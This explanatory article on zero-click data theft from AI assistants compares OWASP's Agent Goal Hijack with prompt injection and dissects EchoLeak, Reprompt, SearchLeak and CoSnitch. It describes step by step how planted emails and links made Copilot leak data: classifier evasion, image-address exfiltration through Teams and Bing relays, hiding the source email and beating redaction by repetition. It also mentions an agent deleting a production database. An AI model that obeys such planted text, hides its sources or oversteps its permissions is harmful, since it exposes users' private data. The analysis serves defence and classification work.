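# Zero-click data theft from AI assistants and browser agents: is it agent goal hijacking or ordinary prompt injection?

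## What is agent goal hijacking, and how is it said to differ from prompt injection?

Agent goal hijacking is an attack on software that runs on a large language model. The attacker plants instructions where the software will read them, such as in an email, and the software then works towards the attacker's goal without the user noticing. In 2025, security researchers demonstrated several such attacks on widely used products. Text planted in an email, a web form, a shared file or a web page made assistants from Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Perplexity send private data to an outsider.

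The term "agent goal hijacking" comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit whose ranked lists of software weaknesses many companies use as checklists. On 9 December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, meaning systems that plan, decide and act with some independence. Agent Goal Hijack is first on the list, labelled ASI01 after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, three leaders of that initiative, gave EchoLeak as their example of ASI01 in the post announcing the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and the first of the 2025 attacks to become widely known.

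However, OWASP's older Top 10 for applications built on large language models already covered attacks through planted text in its first entry, Prompt Injection (LLM01). EchoLeak fits that entry too. This raises the question of whether Agent Goal Hijack is a threat that only agents face or a new name for an older one. The answer depends largely on how these systems take in text.

### One text from several authors

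A language model has a single input. When someone asks an assistant a question, the application around the model combines several pieces of text into that input. The developer's instructions, usually called the system prompt, come near the top and set out the assistant's role and limits. The user's request follows, along with any earlier turns of the conversation. In many products, the application also searches the user's emails, files or records and adds passages that seem to match the request, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model reads all of this text and writes a continuation, which the user sees as the answer.

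Special markers separate the developer's words from the user's, and the companies that make the models train them to give the developer's instructions more weight and to treat a retrieved document as material to work on. Models usually behave this way, but they learned to do so in training, and no part of the program enforces it.

A programmer can send a database a query with blanks in it and supply the values afterwards. The database fixes the query's structure before any value arrives, so a value that looks like a command is still treated as a value. A language model has no equivalent step. It processes the developer's rules and a stranger's email in the same computation, and a sentence in the email worded as an order resembles the orders the model has learned to carry out. Fidelis Security, a vendor, quotes OWASP's statement that an agent "cannot reliably distinguish legitimate instructions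 from attacker-controlled content." A model may ignore a planted order several times and then follow it.

Prompt injection is text that exploits this weakness by making a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the assistant. In the indirect form, the attacker puts it into material that the model will read while working, such as an email, a file or a web page. OWASP made the same distinction in the 2025 edition of its list for language-model applications. According to Sotiropoulos's summary of that edition in *Agentic Security* (2026), direct injections overwrite the system prompt and indirect ones manipulate input from external sources.

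Indirect injection is the form that matters for data theft because the attacker is someone other than the user. The assistant reads the attacker's text while working with the permissions of the employee who owns the mailbox, so the attacker needs no account or password. People who type a direct injection into their own assistant can often reach little that they couldn't reach already.

### Copilots, agents and the space between them

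The products that researchers attacked in 2025 differ in how much they can do. A copilot is an assistant built into workplace software that answers from the user's own emails, files and records. A connector is a link that lets an assistant read or act in another service, such as Gmail or Google Drive, so that a general-purpose chatbot gains some of a copilot's reach. An agentic browser is a web browser whose built-in model can open pages, click and type in the user's logged-in sessions. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, explain the step up with a trip to London. An ordinary browser assistant can summarise what a page says about flights, and an agentic one can take an order to book a flight for next Friday and complete the purchase. (Both work at Brave, which was developing such a browser itself.)

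An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools to complete a task. The tools are software functions, and a request from the model to run one is a tool call. For example, the model might request a search of a customer database. The application runs the search and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and requests the next action. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. Each result may contain text written by someone else.

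Whether EchoLeak was an attack on an agent depends partly on how one describes an agent. OWASP's threat guide *Agentic AI* (2025) describes agents by their planning, memory and use of tools. It also allows for degrees, from workflows that a programmer has fixed in advance to systems in which every decision rests on the model's reasoning. Its patterns include a "RAG-based agent", which draws on outside sources, and it mentions co-pilots as an example of agents that adapt to their users. By that description a workplace copilot is an agent, though a modest one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's description is more demanding. It says that agentic systems pursue underspecified objectives, follow long-term plans and operate without continuous human intervention. A copilot that fetches six emails and writes one answer hardly does that.

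### An invented example

Suppose Ana runs a small office and her mail program has an AI assistant. On Monday she asks it to summarise the weekend's email. One message, from a stranger, advertises office chairs. At the bottom, in white text on a white background, the stranger has added a line asking any assistant that reads the message to find the office alarm code and end its answer with a picture whose web address contains the code.

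The copilot's software collects the weekend's messages, which Ana's account is allowed to read. One of them, from the security company, contains the new alarm code. The software joins the developer's instructions, Ana's request and the messages into one text. This removes the colour, so the white line becomes plain words like the rest. If the attack succeeds, the model writes a good summary and adds, at the end, a reference to an image on the stranger's website, with the alarm code in the image's address.

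The next step involves no artificial intelligence. A chat window is commonly a web page, and a browser displays a picture in a web page by requesting it from the site named in the picture's address. The request includes the full address, with anything the author added to the end. So Ana's browser asks the stranger's server for a picture whose address contains her alarm code. The server records the request, as nearly all servers do, and the stranger has the code by the time Ana has read the first line of her summary. The server can send back a single transparent dot, or nothing.

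The image address is the exit channel, through which the stolen data leaves. Some of the most important defences block the exit channel without stopping the injection. For example, a server can send a web page with a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images and other content. If an image's site isn't on the list, the browser doesn't request the image. If the maker of Ana's copilot had allowed images only from its own sites, she would have seen a broken image and the alarm code would not have leaked.

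The model would still have followed the stranger's instructions. A content security policy is a list of trusted sites and doesn't check what each request contains, so an attacker can still get data out by taking control of a listed site or finding one that passes requests along. Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, notes in *ForcedLeak* that Salesforce had such a policy in place when researchers attacked its Agentforce and sent customer data out through an image address. He classes the attack as a standard instance of what he calls the lethal trifecta: a system with access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted people and some way of sending data out. Ana's copilot has all three, although it can't send email or click links.

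Stolen data can also leave without an image. An agent with an email tool can send it to the attacker. Some assistants can also fetch web pages from the provider's own computers. In a service-side leak, the data goes out through such a fetch and never passes through the victim's device, so a policy in the victim's browser has no effect on it.

Security researchers call attacks like the one on Ana zero-click because the victim does not have to open the message, follow a link or approve anything. The attack still depends on the victim's ordinary use of the assistant. If Ana had not asked for a summary, the advertisement would have sat in her mailbox and done no harm. Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI01 with the same sequence, using a variant of EchoLeak in which a malicious email arrives and the data leaves only when the user later asks Copilot to summarise the thread.

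Some systems weaken even that condition. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that designers give agents triggers, or conditions for acting, and a trigger can be the arrival of a message. Bhavsar, Branconier and Lacey, in *OWASP ASI01*, imagine an insurer's claims agent that monitors incoming mail and reads every attachment. In that example, the ordinary use was switching the agent on, which somebody did months earlier, and the attacker can choose when to attack.

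### What OWASP means by Agent Goal Hijack

Sotiropoulos, who chaired the work on the agentic Top 10, defines ASI01 as attackers manipulating an agent's natural-language input to alter its intended goals, so that data leaks, outputs change or outsiders take control of a workflow. More briefly, he says an agent "gets steered toward someone else's objectives". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes it slightly more broadly, as malicious content altering an agent's objectives or decision path.

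Those two wordings can classify the same attack differently. In Sotiropoulos's illustration the goal changes outright, from summarising a thread to collecting old emails and attachments and sending them outside the company. Ana's case is less clear, because her copilot gave her the good summary she asked for but also leaked data. It was hijacked if a changed decision path is enough, but not if the agent must abandon its user's objective. Lakera, a company that sells protection against such attacks, leans towards the first, wider reading. It says the attacker does not need to override the agent's core instructions, only to redirect how the agent interprets its objective. The wide reading seems the only workable one, since a competent thief would want the victim to receive the expected answer. But on that reading it is hard to think of a successful indirect injection into an agent that would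 not count as a goal hijack.

The list of attack routes points the same way. Bhavsar and colleagues, who work at Galileo, a vendor of monitoring tools for AI systems, drew up seven variants from OWASP's ASI01 entry and the companion guide to threats. An attacker can:

- type an override directly into the agent;
- plant instructions in a document or knowledge base that the agent retrieves;
- send them in by email, calendar invitation or shared file;
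- shift the agent's objective bit by bit over a conversation whose single messages all look harmless;
- use a recurring scheduled prompt to reweight the agent's priorities over time;
- corrupt one agent so that it passes bad instructions to others as normal assignments;
- have a compromised tool return instructions along with its results.

Most of these are direct or indirect prompt injection, sorted by what carries the text. The routes through scheduled prompts and through other agents do require a system that runs scheduled tasks or works with other agents, which a chatbot that answers one question at a time does not do. Galileo illustrates the route through other agents with an invented law firm that uses several of them to review contracts. Opposing counsel hides an instruction in the boilerplate, which makes the intake agent label an unfavourable indemnity clause as standard. The compliance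 agent accepts the label and skips its detailed check, and the risk-scoring agent lowers its score. The planted instruction has then misled three agents, each with its own permissions. None of the 2025 data thefts that made the subject famous depended on such a chain.

Bhavsar and colleagues argue that ASI01 differs from prompt injection because its effects compound. Injecting text into a static language model produces one bad response, whereas hijacking an agent produces a sequence of database queries, tool calls and delegated tasks that serve the attacker's objective. In their insurance example, a damage report with hidden instructions leads the claims agent to pull thirty days of commercial property claims from the database, compile them and email them to an outside address. A plain chatbot that read the same report could at worst have described the damage wrongly. The agent's actions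 pass every permission check because it is entitled to use both the database and the mail tool.

This is a convincing account of what can go wrong with agents, and it is certainly a reason to worry more about an injection when the target has more tools, but it is less convincing as a way to separate goal hijacking from prompt injection. The theft of Ana's alarm code took only one bad response, because that response contained the means of sending the code out. According to the same paper, EchoLeak also "targeted a copilot with limited autonomy", so by this distinction OWASP's leading example of Agent Goal Hijack would be ordinary prompt injection. The compounding effect concerns consequences, and Lakera describes the attack on agents as "the same technique" even though it stresses how much worse the results are.

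### The neighbouring entries

ASI01 is closely related to other entries on OWASP's list. The definitions below follow Sotiropoulos, the examples come from OWASP's launch post, and the boundaries in the last column follow Bhavsar and colleagues' paraphrase.

| Entry | What it covers | OWASP's example | Boundary with ASI01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Manipulated natural-language input alters an agent's intended goals | EchoLeak | |
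| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | An agent uses legitimate tools to harmful effect | Amazon Q, a coding assistant | Takes in the harm that a hijacked agent goes on to do with a tool |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Attackers plant content in document stores, memory or context windows | An attack on the memory of Google's Gemini | Takes in lasting corruption of stored context |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Compromised or malicious agents deviate from their intended goals | Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database | Takes in drift that no attacker drives |

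On paper, ASI01 (goal hijack) covers the change in an agent's purpose, and ASI02 (tool misuse) covers the damage that follows. In an example from Sotiropoulos, an agent has a tool that accepts requests such as clearing out old items. An attacker's crafted input leads the agent to treat valid records as old, delete them, and email the details to an outside address. The agent was still doing its assigned job of tidying up, so one could call this tool misuse without goal hijack. Still, the harms in his definition of ASI02 (stolen data, manipulated output, hijacked workflows) largely repeat those in his definition of ASI01, and in a case of data theft the tool misuse is generally how the goal hijack takes effect.

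Whether an attack falls under ASI06 depends on how long the planted text lasts. For Bhavsar and colleagues, the entry concerns persistent corruption, as in the Gemini attack, where crafted text enters the assistant's long-term memory and affects its answers weeks later. That distinction is sensible, but Sotiropoulos's definition also includes the context window, the text a model takes in at one time, and every indirect injection ends up there, however briefly. Galileo admits that its own retail case falls between the entries. In that case, a supplier hides instructions in a product description, the description stays in the shop's knowledge base for weeks, and the shopping assistant tells customers that rival products have been recalled.

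The sources disagree about ASI10, the entry for rogue agents. Bhavsar and colleagues reserve it for agents that drift without an attacker. Sotiropoulos, who helped write the entry, counts repeated injections and compromised components among the causes. Fidelis Security's summary covers agents that leave their intended scope, whether because of a compromise or on their own. If Sotiropoulos is right, an agent that an outsider has hijacked often enough becomes a rogue agent, so the presence of an attacker cannot distinguish rogue agents from hijacked ones.

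### The older list

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write that the OWASP project had "already talked about excessive agency" and wanted to go deeper. Excessive Agency is an entry on the older list. According to Sotiropoulos's summary, its 2025 version describes language-model systems that gain the power to act through extensions, tools or plugins. It adds that agents choose extensions dynamically and call the model repeatedly, using earlier outputs to guide later actions. That is a fair description of an agent, and it was published before the agentic list, so a reader with only the 2025 list could easily have classified the claims-agent attack as a prompt injection into a system with excessive agency.

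OWASP's guide to agentic threats describes them as "either new or agentic variations of existing threats". It relates tool misuse to Excessive Agency but holds that agents bring new complexities. It treats knowledge poisoning and indirect prompt injection through retrieved documents as foundational problems of language models, and refers readers to the older list for them. By that rule, the theft of Ana's alarm code belongs on the older list. The launch post is much bolder, and ends its survey of incidents by claiming that the nature of security "changed forever" once AI began taking actions. But its example for ASI01 reached its data through retrieval.

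The new edition of the older list, published in August 2026, kept Prompt Injection in first place. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a vendor's glossary, paraphrases the entry as untrusted input that alters the model's instructions, either directly or through content that the model retrieves. TechRepublic summarizes ASI01 in nearly the same way, as malicious content that alters an agent's objectives or decision path. If an agent's objective exists only as instructions in the text that its model reads, it is not obvious that altering the objective differs from altering the instructions.

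ReversingLabs reports that Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third. CyberSaint takes the rise as a sign that losses are now concentrated in autonomous systems, though the ranking was based mostly on a community vote. OWASP (2026) says the edition expands its mappings to other frameworks, including the agentic Top 10. So OWASP intends the lists to be used together, and an incident that falls under LLM01 can also fall under ASI01.

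### How OWASP classifies the 2025 attacks

OWASP also keeps a public table of agentic exploits and incidents on GitHub and gives the entries ASI labels. *ASI Tracker* (ppcvote, 2026), an outside contributor's proposal to add three incidents involving cryptocurrency agents, quotes the table's admission rules. An entry must analyse its incident "with agentic threats in mind", going beyond labels such as data leak and prompt injection, and must concern an agentic application rather than a simple chatbot. These rules are reasonable for a table of agentic incidents, but contributors have to look for an agentic label before they can submit, so an ASI label in the table is poor evidence that an attack differs from prompt injection.

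In May 2026, OWASP's table listed the attack as "EchoLeak (Zero-Click Prompt Injection)" and gave it three labels, ASI01, ASI02 and ASI06. ASI06, memory and context poisoning, fits only if read broadly, since the attack consisted of an email that Copilot retrieved. Multiple labels were common. The table gave five to an attack in which the text of an issue posted on a public code repository led a developer's agent to leak private code, and seven of the possible ten to a February 2025 attack on OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent.

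OWASP classified the other 2025 thefts less consistently. A revision of its table, which contributors drafted in autumn 2025 before the Top 10 was final, labelled ForcedLeak as both ASI01 and ASI02. ASI01 was then called Agent Behaviour Hijack, arguably a better name for an attack that can leave the user's goal intact. EchoLeak had a single label, Goal Manipulation, from an earlier OWASP scheme. ShadowLeak, in which an injected email turned ChatGPT's Deep Research feature against the user's own Gmail account, had appeared in the previous version with its category "unspecified". The table had no row for AgentFlayer, an attack through ChatGPT's connectors, or for the attack on Perplexity's Comet browser, even though Comet can click and type in a user's logged-in accounts and is much closer to a full agent than the copilot OWASP chose as its example.

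## How did EchoLeak get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot?

EchoLeak, which OWASP chose as its example of Agent Goal Hijack, began with a single email that anyone could have sent from any address. The email sat in an employee's mailbox until the employee asked Microsoft 365 Copilot about a topic the email appeared to cover. Copilot's answer then included an image whose web address contained private data, and the employee's browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image.

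Aim Labs, the research team at the company Aim Security, discovered the flaw, and nearly everything publicly known about how it worked comes from that team. Its head, Ravia (2025), described the whole sequence in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the only first-hand account of the method. Microsoft confirmed the flaw in one sentence that mentions "AI command injection" but does not explain the method. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, give a fuller timeline and clearly explain what the attacker needed, but they worked only from public material and did not reproduce the attack.

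### From report to repair

EchoLeak was discovered and reported to Microsoft in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft had partially fixed the flaw by April and fully fixed it in May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, where Copilot runs, so customers had nothing to install.

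On 11 June, Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and Aim published its account. Microsoft had reserved the number on 9 April, according to GCVE's copy of the entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), told users that the company had already fully mitigated the flaw and was publishing the entry for transparency. Reddy and Gujral refer at one point to "emergency patches", which is hard to reconcile with their own timeline, where the repair took about four months.

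### Getting the email in front of the model

Only a company's own employees can use its Copilot, but Copilot reads material that outsiders can write. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches their mailbox, OneDrive and SharePoint files, and Teams chats through Microsoft Graph, the service that connects Microsoft's office products. It puts the passages that seem relevant into the model's context together, so a stranger's email can end up beside a confidential file.

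The attacker's email therefore has to match a question nobody has asked yet. To explain the problem, Ravia assumes that Copilot searches by meaning, as many such systems do. An embedding model turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, which can be pictured as points in space. Texts with similar meanings get nearby points, and the software retrieves the passages closest to the question. A short email occupies one point, so only a narrow range of questions will retrieve it.

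Aim's solution was what Ravia calls RAG spraying. A search system usually cuts a long document into chunks and gives each chunk its own point, so a long email can cover many topics. Aim's email looked like a collection of office guides to subjects such as onboarding and leave of absence, with the same hidden request under every heading.

The team had also considered a more elaborate method, in which an attacker would scatter copies of one instruction over the whole space by changing random characters in each copy. It found that such changes could move a text's point a long way, although a language model could probably still read the text. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. That was lower than the similarity between the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science".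 However, doing this well requires knowing which embedding model the target uses, and Aim didn't know Copilot's.

Ravia reports that the headings were enough for Copilot to retrieve the email when asked about various topics. He gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often everyday questions would have triggered the attack.

### The safeguards, one by one

Microsoft had several defences meant to stop an email like this from leaking data. The first was a classifier, a program that examines incoming text for signs of injection (Microsoft calls the attack XPIA, for cross-prompt injection attack) and is supposed to keep suspicious text away from the model. Aim got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning Copilot or AI. Ravia blames a shortage of good examples for training such classifiers, given the variety of topics, tones and languages in which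 an injection can be written. A more basic problem is that much legitimate office mail asks its reader to find something in a document and act on it, so blocking every such request would block much of the mailbox.

Once in the context, the email instructed the model to end its answer with a link to the attacker's site and to add the most sensitive information it could find to the link's address. As a further defence, Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers before showing them. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that the chat page converts into formatted text. Microsoft's filter recognised the usual form of Markdown link, with the address next to the link's text, but missed a form that puts the address on a separate line. Aim could already steal data this way if the victim clicked the link.

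Aim removed the need for a click by using an image instead of a link. Markdown syntax for images is similar to its syntax for links, the filter had the same gap for both, and browsers load images automatically.

The content security policy of Copilot's web page allowed images only from a few dozen listed sites, nearly all Microsoft's own, so it blocked images from the attacker's site. Aim searched the list for a service that would fetch any address passed to it. A SharePoint function did this, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to a site belonging to the attacker. Aim then found a preview function in Microsoft Teams that did the same without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and the Teams server requested the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data.

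Aim also tried to hide the attack from the user. Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, which would have drawn attention to a strange email. Aim therefore wrote in the email that, for compliance reasons, its "recipient" must never mention it, and Copilot left it out of its references. Reddy and Gujral think the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

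Two of these failures had little to do with language models. A filter that misses one of several ways to write a link is a programming oversight, and security testers have long looked for trusted servers that will fetch an outsider's URL. But neither failure would have mattered here if the model had treated the email only as material to summarise. The classifier was the only defence aimed at that problem, and careful wording got past it.

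### What the user did, and what Copilot did

The user asked Copilot a question in the normal course of work. They did not have to open the email, click anything or approve anything. Ravia says that, as far as Aim knows, no user behaviour or administrator setting could have prevented the theft. Reddy and Gujral note that the attack still requires the victim to use Copilot at least occasionally.

Neither account describes the model choosing to call a tool. Copilot's software ran the search because the user had asked a question, and the model wrote one answer. The model couldn't have emailed the data to the attacker, because Copilot couldn't send email on its own. Reddy and Gujral write that the email "could coerce Copilot into accessing internal files", but on Ravia's account the internal material was already in the context when the model read the attacker's instructions. The attack could steal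 the conversation up to that point, whatever the search had fetched, and details that Copilot loads in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation, but it did not send the model to look for a particular contract. The scenario Sotiropoulos uses to illustrate Agent Goal Hijack, in which Copilot goes and collects old emails and attachments, is therefore more agentic than the attack Aim disclosed.

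The access rights were the employee's own, and the attacker obtained whatever part of the employee's data the question had brought into the context.

The data travelled from Copilot's answer to the employee's browser, then to Teams, then to the attacker. The leak was only partly service-side, because the data passed through the victim's device before a Microsoft server made the last request. A company watching its own network would have seen a browser contacting Microsoft Teams.

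Aim's claim to have found the first zero-click flaw of this kind depends on which earlier attacks count. Ravia acknowledges that researchers had already stolen data through chatbots, but says that the user had to direct the chatbot to a hostile document or that the attack could take only very restricted data. EchoLeak had neither limit. Willison, in a post that shares the title *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called it an extended variant of thefts that people had already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions seem fair, because EchoLeak sent data out by a familiar route but improved on earlier attacks by getting the email retrieved without the user's help.

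### What Aim means by "LLM scope violation"

Ravia classifies EchoLeak as indirect prompt injection, but thinks that category is too broad to help defenders much. He proposes a narrower term, LLM scope violation, for when instructions from an untrusted source make a model "attend to trusted data in the model's context without the user's explicit consent". In EchoLeak, the untrusted source was an email from outside the company, and the trusted data was everything else in the context.

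He compares it with a feature of the Unix operating system that lets an ordinary user start certain programs that run with their owner's higher privileges. If such a program follows instructions from anyone, anyone can use those privileges. Copilot was in the same position, because the email's sender had no access to the company's files, but the model that read the email did.

Ravia argues for coining a term because a precise name can lead to a precise defence. Programmers had long known about buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than a region of memory can hold. Distinguishing the kind that happens on the stack, an area of memory, helped them develop "stack canaries", values that a program checks for damage before it continues. Ravia hopes for a similarly specific defence here. He says the clue in EchoLeak was an email that referred to information outside itself.

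This observation helps show where the danger lies, but it is less clear that it can serve as a test. Ordinary emails often refer to outside information. If a customer writes "please send me the figures we discussed", an assistant helping to draft the reply has to look at the figures. Whether the user has consented depends on what the user asked for, and users rarely spell this out. Aim sells a filter that it says detects scope violations, so it had a commercial reason to present them as a distinct threat.

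"Scope violation" also describes EchoLeak differently from "Agent Goal Hijack". Ravia defines it by which text may draw on which data, without assuming anything about the assistant's objectives or independence. A scope violation could therefore occur even if the assistant answered every question perfectly and never acted on its own, which is roughly what happened in EchoLeak.

### Why the flaw has two severity scores

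Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, scored it at 7.5 (high). Both used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates a flaw in eight respects and combines the ratings with a fixed formula.

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025) lists both assessments, which agree on six of the eight ratings: an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, the attack is not complex, it requires no privileges, it requires no user interaction, the loss of confidentiality is high, and the service stays available.

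| Rating | Microsoft | NVD | NIST's reason for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: does the damage extend beyond the part of the system with the flaw? | Changed (it does) | Unchanged (it does not) | "No identification of security boundaries being crossed" |
| Integrity: can the attacker alter data? | Low | None | "No integrity impacts identified" |

The formula adds a figure for how easy the flaw is to exploit, 3.9 in both assessments, to a figure for its impact. When the scope changes, the formula also weights the impact more heavily and multiplies the total by 1.08. GCVE's record gives the impact as 3.6 for the NVD and 4.7 for Microsoft, so the sums come out as follows, rounded up to one decimal place:

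- NVD: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5
- Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) = 9.3

The scope rating affects the score more than the integrity rating does. The formula would have given 8.6 if the NVD had changed only scope, and 8.2 if it had changed only integrity.

Scope in this system is related to scope in Aim's phrase, but the two are not the same. Ravia argues that EchoLeak crossed a boundary between outside mail and internal data, and Microsoft's rating is compatible with that. NIST commented that it was unclear whether the scope changed, and it gave the same explanation for eleven other Microsoft flaws on the list. Microsoft's one-sentence description identifies no boundary, so an analyst working from it would have had little basis for deciding. I would not read much into the gap between 7.5 and 9.3, since both scores are for the same theft. It is less clear what Microsoft meant by a low loss of integrity,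 but it may have been thinking of the attacker's influence over the answer that the user reads.

Both assessors recorded that the attack needed no user interaction. They evidently did not count the victim's own question to Copilot.

### Was it used, and what did Microsoft change?

No one has reported that criminals used EchoLeak. Microsoft marked it as not exploited in its advisory, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in its assessment of 14 June, though it judged that attackers could automate the attack. The evidence that no one exploited EchoLeak comes mainly from Microsoft, because Copilot ran on Microsoft's servers and a victim would have had very little to notice.

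Microsoft has not published a description of its fix. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from external mail, and say Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Stripping the links and images would make it harder to get data out this way. Keeping external mail separate from internal files would protect more, since the model would no longer read the two together, but it would also make Copilot less useful to anyone whose work depends on correspondence with outsiders.

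In October 2025, Microsoft disclosed another information-leak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists it with the same 9.3 severity score and eight underlying ratings as EchoLeak, and also with no known exploitation. The entry attributes the vulnerability to command injection but does not describe an attack, so we can't tell how closely it resembled EchoLeak.

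### Later attacks on Copilot

The three later Copilot attacks with published methods came from Varonis, a data-security company. Two of them targeted Copilot Personal, the consumer version, which doesn't have access to a company's files by default.

| Attack | Product | What the victim did | Where the attacker's text came in | How the data left | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked a question | An email that Copilot retrieved | An image request relayed by Teams | May 2025 |
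| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Clicked a link | The link, then pages that Copilot fetched | Copilot's own page visits | January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Clicked a link | The link | An image request relayed by Bing | By June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Clicked a link | The link | Copilot's own page visits | August 2026 |

All three of Varonis's attacks needed a click, so unlike EchoLeak, none was zero-click. Copilot's pages accepted a question in the web address, so an attacker could write a link to a genuine Microsoft address that opened the assistant with their question already filled in. The victim only had to click the link for Copilot to run the attacker's request in the victim's logged-in session.

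Text from the link reached the model as if it were the user's own request, which the model is supposed to follow. In EchoLeak, the model read the attacker's words as part of an email, so its training to treat documents as material to work on had at least a chance of helping. With the link, there was also no goal to hijack, because the victim had not asked Copilot to do anything. If "hijack" fits these cases at all, the attacker hijacked the session.

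#### Reprompt

According to BeyondMachines' *Reprompt*, the Reprompt flaw was reported to Microsoft on 31 August 2025 and patched on 13 January 2026. A day later, Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*, described it as already fixed.

Copilot's ability to visit web pages let the data out, because the address of a page on the attacker's server could contain it. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) explains that Copilot had two protections against this. It generally wouldn't visit an address without a plausible reason, so Varonis presented the visit as a puzzle that the user needed help with. It could also remove sensitive information from an address before visiting it, but only on the first attempt, so Varonis told Copilot to do everything twice. In one test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the address on the first visit and sent it on the second.

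The attack could then continue for as long as the attacker liked. Each page that Copilot fetched contained the next instruction, so the server could request the user's location, then a summary of the last conversation, and choose its next request based on the answers. The theft continued after the victim closed the Copilot tab, which suggests that Microsoft's servers fetched the pages without involving the victim's browser. Anyone who inspected the original link would have found only the first request.

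Reprompt's victim needs no plugin or connector and does not have to type anything to Copilot, which is why Varonis calls the attack "fundamentally different" from EchoLeak. But Reprompt's victim does have to click a stranger's link, which EchoLeak's did not, and it is not obvious which condition an attacker would find easier to meet. More importantly, the model wrote a single answer in EchoLeak, whereas in Reprompt it made a series of tool calls, each depending on the result of the one before. Reprompt therefore comes much closer to the compounding effect that Bhavsar and colleagues regard as the mark of Agent Goal Hijack, and it did so in a consumer chatbot.

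#### SearchLeak

SearchLeak is the attack most similar to EchoLeak, because it also targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot and got data out in almost the same way. Microsoft gave it a CVE number on 4 June 2026, according to The Next Web, and Varonis published *SearchLeak* (2026) on 15 June, after the flaw was fixed. The attack used a link containing instructions for Enterprise Search, the part of Copilot that looks through a company's emails, meetings and files. The instructions were to search the victim's mailbox, take the title of an email, and put it in the address of an image.

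By this time Microsoft had a different defence against dangerous output. Copilot wrapped its finished answer in a tag that makes the browser show formatting code as plain text, so an image instruction would appear as characters instead of loading an image. But Copilot displays an answer while it is still writing it, so the browser requested the image before the answer was complete and the wrapping was applied.

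The content security policy still limited where images could come from, so Varonis used Bing, Microsoft's search engine, as a relay. Bing's search-by-image feature takes an image's address, which Bing's server then fetches. The victim's browser contacted Bing, as the policy allowed, and Bing delivered the email title to the attacker. Bing was already on the list of permitted sites that Ravia had published a year earlier, when he described the relay through Teams. Microsoft seems to have closed the relay that Aim reported without removing or checking every other listed service that fetches addresses on request.

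The SearchLeak link let the attacker specify what Copilot searched for, whereas EchoLeak could take only what the victim's question had brought into the context. As in EchoLeak, Copilot searched with the victim's access rights. Varonis lists salary information, acquisition plans and meeting notes among the data within reach. Its published example steals one email title, but even a title can be sensitive, since many services put login codes in the subject line.

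Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical, but The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports scores of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the NVD. The required click may explain Microsoft's score, because changing only user interaction from none to required in the NVD's ratings for EchoLeak also gives 6.5. Microsoft's score fell from 9.3 for EchoLeak to 6.5 for SearchLeak, although the later attacker could reach more. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), from Thailand's national response team, describes SearchLeak as a research demonstration and mentions no reports of active exploitation.

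#### CoSnitch

The most recent case is CoSnitch, which Varonis reported in December 2025 and Microsoft fixed on 18 August 2026. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* (2026) says it affects only the consumer edition, and United Nations University gives its severity score as 8.8. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports no sign that anyone had exploited it.

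Here the question in the link only filled in the input box, and Copilot ran it automatically only if the address also included a second, undocumented setting. The researchers learned of the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why a link could not start a request automatically. Copilot named the setting in one of its explanations but wrongly said that it no longer worked.

CoSnitch could reach more data than Reprompt because many users had connected Copilot to Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar. In Varonis's tests, the request from the link made Copilot search a connected Gmail account, find a message containing a password, and send out the text by visiting a page with that text in its address. The user only clicked a link, and the model then made at least two tool calls, a search and a page visit.

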